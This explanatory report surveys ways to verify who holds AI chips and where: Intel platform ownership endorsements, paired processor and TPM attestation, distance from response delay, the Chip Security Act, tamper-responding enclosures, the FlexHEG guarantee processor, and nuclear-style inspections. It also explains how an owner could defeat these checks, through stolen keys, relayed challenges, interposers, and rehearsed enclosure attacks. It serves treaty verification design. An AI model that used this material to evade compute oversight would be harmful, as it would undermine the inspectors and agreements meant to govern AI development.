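Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, or POE. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out the format in a draft that Intel could still change. An endorsement contains:

- the platform's identifier, a string of 16 or 32 bytes that also appears in the processor's attestations
- the owner's name, preferably an internet domain that the owner controls
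- the dates between which the endorsement is valid
- a signature, with certificates that lead back to an authority the verifier trusts

The verifier compares the identifier with the one in the processor's report. If they match, and the dates and signature are valid, it adds the owner's name to its verdict.

The verifier has to trust Intel for the processor's report and the signer for the owner's name. Intel's draft doesn't appoint anyone to approve signers, so each verifier decides whose signatures to accept. Because the signer and the owner can be different organisations, Bronk and colleagues recommend that the verifier's software display both names.

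The format has no field for an address or for the security of the building. A verifier has to infer these from the owner's reputation, which works well for Google but badly for an unknown company. The endorsement covers only the Intel platform, so a GPU in the same server needs its own link to the processor. The Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent endorsement for AMD's SEV-SNP.

A factory reset changes the identifier. Intel recommends a reset when a server changes hands, so that the server's new reports no longer match the previous owner's endorsement. The Ritual engineer also sees the reset as a way to recover from key theft, because a verifier that compares reports with current endorsements will reject a forged report with the old identifier.

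The verifier does need the current endorsements, though. Intel's draft includes no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. A forger with the old key could apparently keep using the old endorsement until it expired, unless the verifier looked for a newer one or rejected the certificate behind it. Bronk and colleagues advise signers to keep the validity period short. Signers can also divide their machines among several certificates, so that revoking one certificate cancels a whole batch of endorsements. Under a treaty, inspectors would probably want endorsements that lasted weeks, and an explanation whenever an identifier on their list disappeared.

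Deployment has barely begun. When the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, apparently in the first half of 2026, Intel hadn't released any tools for POE. It has since released the first version of a generator. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, describes a tool that extracts identifiers from certificates and attestations. It doesn't yet produce the signed endorsements. For now, operators have to distribute endorsements separately from attestations. Intel has described a later version that would put both in one file, and the Ritual engineer expects operators to wait for it.

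### Human witnesses

POE needs an operator who is willing to sign. Proof of Cloud is an attempt to manage without one. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the phrase for any cryptographic proof that hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. It is also the name of a group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which maintains a database of approved hardware. Its scheme has three levels:

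| Level | Evidence | Status in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People check that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control | In use |
| 2 | A second security chip links the processor's report to the provider | Specified only |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Specified only |

At level 1, the input is a machine's hardware identifier, and the verifier has to trust the witnesses. *Proof of Cloud*, a page from iExec, a company that promotes the scheme, says a group of independent members must all approve a machine before it enters a permanent public registry. According to the Ritual engineer, the registry had no public search interface yet. The alliance's website accepted attestations for checking through the companies Phala and Nillion.

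The Ritual engineer also objects that checking processors one by one doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a cloud with millions of machines, but less so for a treaty that covers a few large sites. If a witness needed 15 minutes for each server, the 1,250 servers in Gloria Z's example would take about 313 hours, or two working weeks for a team of four. The harder problem is that a witness sees each machine only once. The owner could move or open it the next day, and until level 3 exists, the registry would still list it as approved.

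### A second security chip

Level 2 comes from a design called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The processor maker certifies the processor's report, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM's.

The obvious way to cheat is to mix evidence from two machines. An operator might run the protected virtual machine in a private workshop and present TPM evidence from a genuine cloud server. Each report would be valid by itself. DCEA prevents this by linking the two reports. On a server that a customer rents whole, it works like this:

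1. As the server starts, a feature of the Intel processor measures the firmware, the hypervisor and a software TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved configuration. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its processor report.
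4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both reports. It checks the two certificate chains, the key's hash and the nonce, and confirms that the measurements in the two reports agree.

Matching measurements don't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate for the physical TPM identifies the machine. The measurements and the key's hash then link that machine to the virtual machine.

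With POE alone, a dishonest provider could run a modified hypervisor on properly endorsed hardware. DCEA also covers this case, because a modified hypervisor changes the records in the physical TPM and the signing key then stops working. In a simpler version for ordinary cloud customers, the provider runs the virtual TPM. This version is weaker because the verifier has to rely on the provider to run that TPM honestly.

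Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA ties the virtual machine to the certified server even if an attacker controls all the host's software. They built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX and found the extra delay low enough for practical use. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurement registers DCEA needs. Arm's equivalent has them, but the researchers knew of no commodity hardware that supports it.

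The proof assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its own hardware and that nobody can forge a hardware signature. Both are large assumptions, and WireTap and TEE.fail make the second harder to accept. The link between the two reports depends on the processor's report being true, so a stolen processor key could undermine it. A verifier could reduce this risk with a list of which processor belongs with which TPM. The processor's report contains a unique hardware identifier, so such a list is feasible, and POE could supply part of it.

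### What the cloud companies sign

The three largest cloud companies handle custody differently. The Ritual engineer compared them, along with smaller hosting companies such as OVH and OpenMetal, in the first half of 2026:

| Service | Custody endorsement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Yes. One AWS signature covers both the software and the operator | No hardware memory encryption, so it offers no protection from an AWS insider with physical access |
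| Microsoft Azure | Yes. The virtual TPM's certificate leads back to a Microsoft root | The processor's report measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's system |
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | No | A report doesn't show that the machine belongs to Google |
| Google Confidential Space | Yes. Google signs a token | Runs only containers (packaged applications), not whole virtual machines |
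| OVH and OpenMetal | No | A report doesn't identify the host |

Secret Network, the blockchain network whose test version admitted a forged attestation, already uses Azure's signature to let Azure-hosted machines join automatically. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. However, a verifier that relies on Azure's signature has to check two sets of certificates and can't confirm that Microsoft's published source code matches the running software.

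Google may be closest to a clean solution, because its virtual machines use Intel's standard attestation with no proprietary layer. A POE signed by Google would fit with little extra work. Google was reportedly trying to tie TDX reports to its records of its machines, perhaps by the middle of 2026. The Ritual engineer didn't know whether that work would include POE.

Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's June 2024 description of the system, checks begin at the factory, where staff record each server's components and photograph them at high resolution before sealing the server. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams examine it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys in the server's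 security chip, and customers' devices refuse to send data to a server without this certificate.

Apple's approach combines an inventory, a witness and an endorsement, and it starts before a customer's data reaches the machine. It suits Apple partly because Apple designs the chips, owns the servers and wants to find any tampering. Imaging also has a limit. Flashbots' *ZTEE* points out that a copied key, unlike an added circuit, may leave no physical trace. Up to ten parties may have access to a chip between fabrication and delivery, and any of them that generates the key outside the chip can keep a copy.

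### Distance from delay

A verifier can get some evidence of location without asking anyone to sign for it, by timing the answer to a nonce. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the device can be no farther away than

d = v × t / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre.

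| Round trip | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms | 1 km | 1.5 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Suppose a buyer says that a GPU is in Singapore, and a verifier's computer there gets an answer from it in 10 milliseconds. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the answer couldn't have come from there, even at light speed. But the GPU could be anywhere within a circle around Singapore that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Timing an answer to a second computer in another city would give a second circle, and the GPU would have to be where the two overlap.

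The light-speed figure is safer to use against a state, which could build a radio link faster than fibre because radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a compliant chip 800 kilometres away might well miss a 10-millisecond deadline. Rezabek and colleagues cite this kind of noise as a weakness of delay-based methods. Network noise can only make a device look farther away than it is, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the device is close, but a slow one doesn't show much.

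The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, an honest chip has to be within 600 kilometres over fibre. The verifier can't safely shrink the circle to that size, because a faster computer with a stolen key might sign in 1 millisecond and be up to 900 kilometres away.

A stolen key would cause a bigger problem, because the limit applies to whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip that does the work. Someone who had extracted a GPU's key could leave it on a small computer in Singapore and ship the GPU anywhere. For now, tying the limit to the key favours the verifier, since none of the three interposer attacks of 2025 extracted a key from a GPU. A smuggler who resells an intact GPU also sends its key, so the GPU can no longer answer in time. It might not answer at all, so the rule has to treat a missing answer as a possible diversion.

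Measuring delay is a much weaker check on a training run at a declared site, because the registered chips may all respond from the right city while unregistered chips run elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location check. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips. By July 2026, there was a move to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

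The House's final version includes all three, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported on 8 December that a senior Republican had released the text and that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the bill, but The Business Times expected it to pass within days.

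The act doesn't necessarily require chips to report their location. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose from several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks by signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements from companies. These options roughly match the witness, endorsement and timed answer described above.

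Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer could prepare for them. The committee's version also limited the department to techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law. If the final text keeps that limit, the first rules probably can't require hardware that nobody has built yet.

The industry disagrees about whether the tracking requirements are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

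Nvidia had already built something similar. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had developed software, starting with Blackwell chips, that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest buyer show where its chips are, but a smuggler would leave it out. According to Newsroom America, Foster's account went further than anything Nvidia had said in public by November 2026.

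### When the operator is the suspect

A verifier that relies on a custody endorsement has to trust whoever signed it, which in a commercial cloud is usually the operator. One reader of the Ritual essay asked whether its message was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The Ritual engineer replied that the hardware couldn't prove physical custody but a large cloud company could provide it, and conceded that endorsements don't protect against a government with power over the company.

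In a treaty, that government may be the one under suspicion. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to protect, but a state with a secret training run isn't disinterested. Its signature on its own servers would still have some value, because it would commit the state to a specific list of machines. If inspectors later found one of those machines in the wrong place, the signed list would be evidence of a false declaration, which a covert adversary would want to avoid.

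The existing designs would allow someone else to sign instead. POE already lets the signer differ from the owner, so an international inspectorate could sign endorsements that name a state's agency as the owner. In DCEA, the inspectorate could certify each server's TPM in place of the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues suggest much the same for machines on an owner's premises, provided the certifier also has tamper-evident enclosures and records of any intrusion.

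A treaty could require several signatures, as the Proof of Cloud Alliance does, perhaps from inspectors on both sides. One honest inspector could then keep a suspicious machine off the list, but one hostile inspector could also block a compliant machine.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the identifier they signed belonged to the server in front of them. Parno's cuckoo attack would work on them too if the server could pass their challenge to another machine. Timing the server's answer wouldn't rule this out inside a building, because even a limit of 1.5 kilometres requires an answer within a hundredth of a millisecond, and signing a report probably takes much longer. It would be simpler for inspectors to disconnect the server from every network and plug in their own equipment.

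An inspector's signature would show where the server was, and who controlled it, on the day of the visit. The owner would get the server back when the inspectors left, and could then open or move it. Unless something would reveal that, the endorsement should expire soon after the visit, however many inspectors signed it.

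## Enclosures and seals that reveal or answer tampering

An inspector's endorsement could last longer if the owner couldn't open the server undetected between visits. Tamper-evident protection, such as a seal, shows afterwards that someone opened the device. Tamper-responding protection detects the opening as it happens and makes the device erase its keys or disable itself.

Suppose an inspector closes up a server in January, and in March the owner opens it and fits an interposer. If the server has only a seal, its attestations keep passing until the inspector comes back in July. The inspector must then doubt every report since January, because a broken seal usually doesn't show when it broke. If the enclosure instead responds to tampering, the server loses its attestation key in March and fails its next challenge, which may be only hours later.

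Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think tamper evidence is enough to verify how an owner has used its chips, as long as tampering with many of them would be detected. Enforcing a promise about future use requires tamper response, because a state that openly abandons an agreement won't care about broken seals. The enclosure has to disable the chip before the state can remove whatever enforces the agreement.

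Either kind of protection has to surround the parts an attacker would tamper with. An enclosure around the GPU alone wouldn't stop someone from placing an interposer between the server's processor and its memory. Enclosures also don't stop software attacks like Fabricked.

### Seals with random patterns

The main precedent comes from nuclear safeguards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has a unique identifier, and inspectors check the seals during visits for signs that someone has moved or used the material.

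An identifier is little use if the owner can make another seal with the same number. A stronger seal includes a random feature that is hard to reproduce, such as reflective particles scattered through a clear coating. The inspector photographs the pattern when applying the seal and compares it with a new photograph on the next visit. The comparison needs enough tolerance that changes in dirt and lighting don't make intact seals fail, but not so much that a rough copy could pass.

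A random pattern on a seal doesn't help if someone can remove the seal and put it back undamaged. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco on tamper-indicating devices and report that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They still think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, and suggest combining several types of seal. Baker and colleagues would also put tamper-evident enclosures on the monitoring equipment that inspectors install, which the owner has just as much reason to alter.

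### Conductive meshes

Banks and cloud companies keep important keys in hardware security modules, small devices that use a key without releasing it. The best-protected ones have a fine conductive mesh in their walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If someone drills through a wall, the reading changes and the module erases its keys. A battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes, which an attacker might use to get around the mesh.

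The US government certifies such modules under FIPS 140, a four-level standard now in its third version, FIPS 140-3. Broadly, level two requires tampering to leave evidence. From level three up, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its critical secrets. The level-three module behind Amazon's key management service has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch. IBM's 4767, a level-four module, has a mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors. A simple switch may catch someone who lifts the lid, but Staat and colleagues consider switches weak against a sophisticated attacker.

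In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at level four, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. That is encouraging, but the makers publish few details, so outside researchers have had less chance to find flaws than they would with an open design. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, but they did so through its software, without having to get past the mesh.

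Researchers have defeated other tamper detection with physical attacks. Some used needle probes on payment terminals, and others probed a chip from the back, according to earlier work listed in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025).

Scaling a mesh up to an AI server is difficult. IBM's modules require intricate manufacturing and intensive quality control. Once a mesh is closed around a device, nobody can open it for a repair and reseal it. AI chips also produce far more heat than a cryptographic module.

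### Keys that depend on the enclosure

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret key. The usual kind is inside a chip and derives the key from, for example, the values that memory cells take when the power comes on. The chip doesn't have to store the key, so an attacker who scans it while it is off finds no key to copy.

The same idea can protect an enclosure. The device measures the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls and derives its attestation key from the result. Cutting the mesh permanently changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key. DICE similarly makes a device's key depend on its firmware. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention a cover of this type that Immler and others proposed for a whole circuit board. The cover doesn't need constant monitoring, so it needs no battery, and an attack while the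 power is off still destroys the key.

Temperature and age also change the measurements slightly, so the device has to correct small errors to get the same key every time, and the more error it corrects, the more damage will go undetected.

Petrie and Aarne point out other weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the device may need active sensors too. The key also passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and someone with the right equipment might read it there. The designers could place those wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

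The third weakness is that a chip that has lost its key can still compute, even though it can't attest. This matters when the aim is to stop an owner from using an altered chip. The chip's maker could encrypt the firmware so that the chip won't run without the key. But with one unencrypted copy of the firmware, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak, the owner could get every chip running again.

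### Radio sensing in a server case

Staat and colleagues looked for a way to protect a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh. They put two antennas inside the metal case and measured how strongly radio signals passed between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so the pattern of strengths serves as a fingerprint of the interior. The system records a reference when someone sets it up and compares each later reading with it. At each frequency the difference is

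d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

where a is the strength in the reference and b is the strength now. If they are equal, d is 0. If the signal has doubled or halved, d is 0.2, and for very large changes d approaches 1. The system averages d over all the frequencies, and an average above a set threshold counts as tampering. It then tells the computer to delete its secrets. A loss of power also has to count as tampering, since someone could alter the monitor while it is off.

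To test this, the researchers had a robot push needles through small holes in the lid to imitate someone probing a circuit. In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. A working Dell server was a harder test because of its fans and changing temperature. The researchers ran the server for 10 days, varying the processor load between 0 and 100%, and tested with a 1-millimetre needle at a depth of 40 millimetres. Detection improved when the system ignored the 30% of frequencies that had varied most during set-up.

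Staat and colleagues call the 10-day result reliable, but readings with and without the needle overlapped slightly at some moments, and the system would have missed the needle then. The robot could reach inside the server through 170 holes, but the test used only 117, in the area that the antennas covered well. The underside of the main circuit board would probably be a blind spot. The system averaged 10 readings of a quarter of a second each, so it would take a couple of seconds to react.

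The researchers got satisfactory results from the radio system, with some loss of accuracy, using radio chips that cost less than $5 each. The antennas can be added to an existing server, and a technician can open the case for a repair and record a new reference afterwards. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to control the recording of new references, or the owner could alter the server and record the altered state as normal.

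Shaygan Tabar and colleagues worked on two problems with the design. A band 7 GHz wide overlaps with frequencies that governments regulate, but a narrower band misses more needles. And a moving fan looks a bit like an intruder. Their solution was to put a panel of 64 small reflectors in the case and switch each one electronically to change how the signals bounce. They tested it in a desktop computer with a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 positions, using a band only 20 MHz wide:

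| Reflector settings | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with the fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with the fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Set with the fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with the fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with the fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning clearly helps, but these figures fall far short of what a data centre would need. False alarms could still occur where the reported rate is zero, because the researchers set each threshold at the largest deviation they had seen without a needle. At one reading a minute, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would produce about 35 alarms a day, which is far too many if each one erases a key. Even with the reflectors tuned, the system missed at least a fifth of the needles when the fan was running. A thin needle is a demanding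 test, though, and opening the lid changes the signal much more.

The reflectors also address an attack that Staat and colleagues had set aside because, they argued, a case's interior is too complicated for an attacker to predict how tampering would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues thought a determined attacker might build a replica, measure the change there and transmit a signal that cancels it in the real case. In their simulation, this hid the needle from the basic system. When the reflectors switched to secret random settings, an attacker who could only send an average correction succeeded less than 10% of the time, given a wide enough band or a well-chosen frequency. The researchers haven't yet combined random settings with settings tuned to ignore the fan.

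### A guarantee processor inside the enclosure

An enclosure can protect whatever chips are inside it, but a stock AI chip isn't designed to report to an inspector. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second chip that is. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The design, known as FlexHEG, has two main parts:

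- A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the second chip.
- The second chip, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction.

The guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against a rule, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. It then signs a statement that the work complied, without revealing the model or the data. It also encrypts what leaves the enclosure, so it can control which other chips use the results.

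This would considerably narrow the gap between check and use, because the guarantee processor monitors the work as it happens and its statement can cover a whole training run. The owner also can't swap the AI chip without opening the enclosure. But the statement wouldn't cover unmodified chips elsewhere.

Even a simple rule takes some care to check across many chips, because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it reports 5,000 operations instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When new data arrives with a higher count for some chip, the processor replaces the old count instead of adding to it.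 They estimate that a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes AI chips normally exchange.

Both sides of an agreement would have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public so experts can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. An enclosure could also hold three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two of them agree on. Changes to the rules would need signatures from a minimum number of the parties, so no government could rewrite them alone.

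The guarantee processor could be part of a future AI chip, where it would be hardest to bypass. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for existing hardware is to replace or reprogram the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers. A separate card would be easier for an owner to disconnect from the AI chip, so this version depends more on its enclosure.

### Disabling the chip

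If the purpose is only to make false attestations impossible, it's enough to erase the keys. To stop further use, the enclosure has to damage the chip. Petrie and Aarne list three possibilities:

- Capacitors charge up during normal operation and send a destructive voltage into the chip when the sensors detect an intrusion. This could work with existing chips.
- Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches, called antifuses, change state and leave the chip permanently unable to work. The designer has to build them into the chip from the start.
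- A small amount of nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat, burns out critical parts. This is the most experimental of the three.

An enemy who could set off this response from a distance could destroy a country's AI chips. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the response circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely. An accidental trigger would also destroy chips, so the sensors would need a far lower false-alarm rate than the radio system has achieved.

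### Cooling and repair

An AI chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without letting a probe in. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling plate is inside, the wall needs openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inward, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. These designs still need to be built and tested.

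Smaller enclosures need to be opened for repairs less often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. On the pessimistic assumption that 300 of the interruptions each required opening an enclosure, an enclosure around one GPU would need opening about once in eight years, one around eight GPUs about once a year, and one around a 72-GPU rack about nine times a year.

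Large enclosures are probably quicker to develop, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. They could contain spare GPUs, so the rack keeps working after a few failures. Spares work better in a rack where every GPU connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts its neighbours. But an attacker who gets into a large enclosure reaches every GPU inside, and a longer wall has more places where there could be a flaw.

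### How close the technology is

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished a major round of data centre construction. In April 2025 they described a prototype that monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail. They expected that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. A full development programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of the data centres it would protect.

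Two surveys rate how feasible these ideas are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate each mechanism and estimate the time needed to design and introduce it. A "high" rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Ansari (April 2026) classes mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative.

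| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | High, 1–5 years | No separate rating |
| Tamper-proof chips that destroy themselves | Medium, 1–5 years | No separate rating |
| Secure identity for each chip | High, 1–3 years | Near-term, as part of a chip registry |
| FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Trusted execution environments | Medium, 1–4 years | Requires R&D, for use in governance |
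| Location from response times | High, 2–4 years | Near-term, if done in software |

Scher and Thiergart look more optimistic than Ansari because they are answering a different question. They assume that governments care about AI risk as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and they call their assumptions very optimistic and their confidence low. Ansari rates what people have publicly built so far, and chooses the more cautious rating where sources disagree. The rating "Requires R&D" means that an idea is plausible but has no working prototype, which can be true of FlexHEG as a whole even though a prototype of the power monitoring exists. The two assessments are therefore fairly compatible, and on either one, large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unlikely.

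They also differ on how long deployment would take. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years, after which inspectors could add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms built into new chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Adding the hardware to existing chips avoids the wait for new chips to become widespread, but someone first has to find all the existing ones.

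Ansari argues that governments should adopt the IAEA's standard, under which an attack must leave evidence, rather than wait for perfect tamper-proofing. A state's best laboratories can edit the circuits of an individual chip, but Ansari thinks it implausible that they could do this to thousands. Petrie and Aarne expect states to be able to defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. They consider an enclosure good enough if cheating costs more than the cheater gains.

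### Practising on copies

The owner of a data centre can buy or build more of the same enclosures, practise opening them in secret, and attempt on the real equipment only the attacks that have proved reliable. Cankaya (2026) considers this problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes a system that checks AI work mainly from outside the servers. Cankaya thinks complete assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, "if ever", particularly when nobody outside knows what that state can do.

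How much practice helps depends on the number of enclosures the owner has to open. If each attempt leaves no trace with probability p, the owner can open n enclosures and stay hidden with probability pⁿ. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that every failure eventually comes to light. For a site with 1,250 servers:

| Chance that one attempt leaves no trace | 12 servers (1%) | 125 servers (10%) | All 1,250 servers |
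|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 28% | Almost none |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

An owner whose technicians fail once in a hundred attempts can alter a dozen servers with little risk, but not the whole site. If practice cut the failure rate to one in ten thousand, the owner could probably alter every server. Ansari's argument that physical attacks don't scale is therefore strongest when each attempt is slow or expensive, and weaker when the only obstacle is the technicians' skill. A hidden flaw in the enclosure's design would be worse, because it could make every attempt succeed. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design might introduce such a flaw, for example a weakness to a particular kind of laser.

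Someone who practises on a spare enclosure can learn how to drill or cut into that design, but the real enclosure has its own random pattern, mesh properties or secret reflector settings. They still have to leave those features intact without having seen how the features respond. This is probably the best reason to build randomness into an enclosure, although it doesn't help if the owner finds a way in that avoids the random features.

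Cankaya still sees some value in seals and unclonable functions, because a covert adversary facing several independent layers of protection has to get through all of them on every attempt. But Cankaya's system does not rely on them alone, and assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards watch the verification equipment for as long as it is in use.

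## Guards, cameras and random inspections

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a gap between check and use for decades. An inspector can weigh a container of plutonium and measure its radiation, but the owner then keeps the container until the next visit. The IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken assurance that an item hasn't changed since someone verified it. Walls, containers and seals make it hard to reach the item undetected, and cameras, sensors or people watch it while the inspectors are away.

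If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the old measurement. A broken seal or a failed camera counts as an anomaly. It doesn't prove that material is missing, so the inspectors measure the material again to find out. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the agency normally protects the material in two ways, so that it doesn't have to remeasure if one fails.

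The IAEA also has ways to stop an owner from showing the same material twice. Inspectors can seal, or "freeze", a stock they haven't measured yet, and they can visit several sites at once in case one has borrowed material from another. At some fuel plants the operator files operating data almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the data with what is there. A data centre's owner could file a daily list of which chip is in which server. The owner would then have submitted the list before learning where the inspectors would look.

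Chip inspections would need shorter notice than nuclear inspections, because a day is plenty of time to take an interposer out of a server. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, although inspectors may make some visits unannounced.

### Where the comparison fails

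Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that there is no known way to confirm that an advanced chip is unaltered without destroying it. If a camera fails for an hour in a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the plutonium again. After the same failure in a server hall, they have to replace the chips, destroy a sample of them for testing, or accept that the chips may have been altered.

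The first check of a chip is also less certain, and continuity of knowledge preserves any flaw already there, including one added at the factory. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

A sealed container of plutonium also sits unchanged, whereas a GPU runs different programs all day, and its owner can change them over the network without going near it. Perfect surveillance of the room would therefore show that the hardware was the same, but not what it was doing. The IAEA can put radiation detectors at a doorway to catch nuclear material leaving, but a GPU in a technician's bag emits no such radiation.

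### Watching a data centre

Cankaya sorts the contents of a monitored data centre by how much attention they need:

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they handle; unusual radio or sound from the servers; the cables of the verifier's equipment; the outside perimeter |
| Occasional random inspection | Simple non-digital parts that control where data can go; the verifier's own sensors; who made each monitoring device; any seals |
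| No trust, even after inspection | Any processor that the party relying on it didn't make at home; any software that this party neither wrote nor can formally verify |

Guards and cameras can show who touched a server and whether the wiring is right, and inspectors don't have to judge the inside of a processor. Both sides can examine the parts they must trust. For example, a simple optical splitter copies a signal from one fibre to another through two fused strands of glass, and an inspector can look at it under a microscope. Cankaya wants such parts to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

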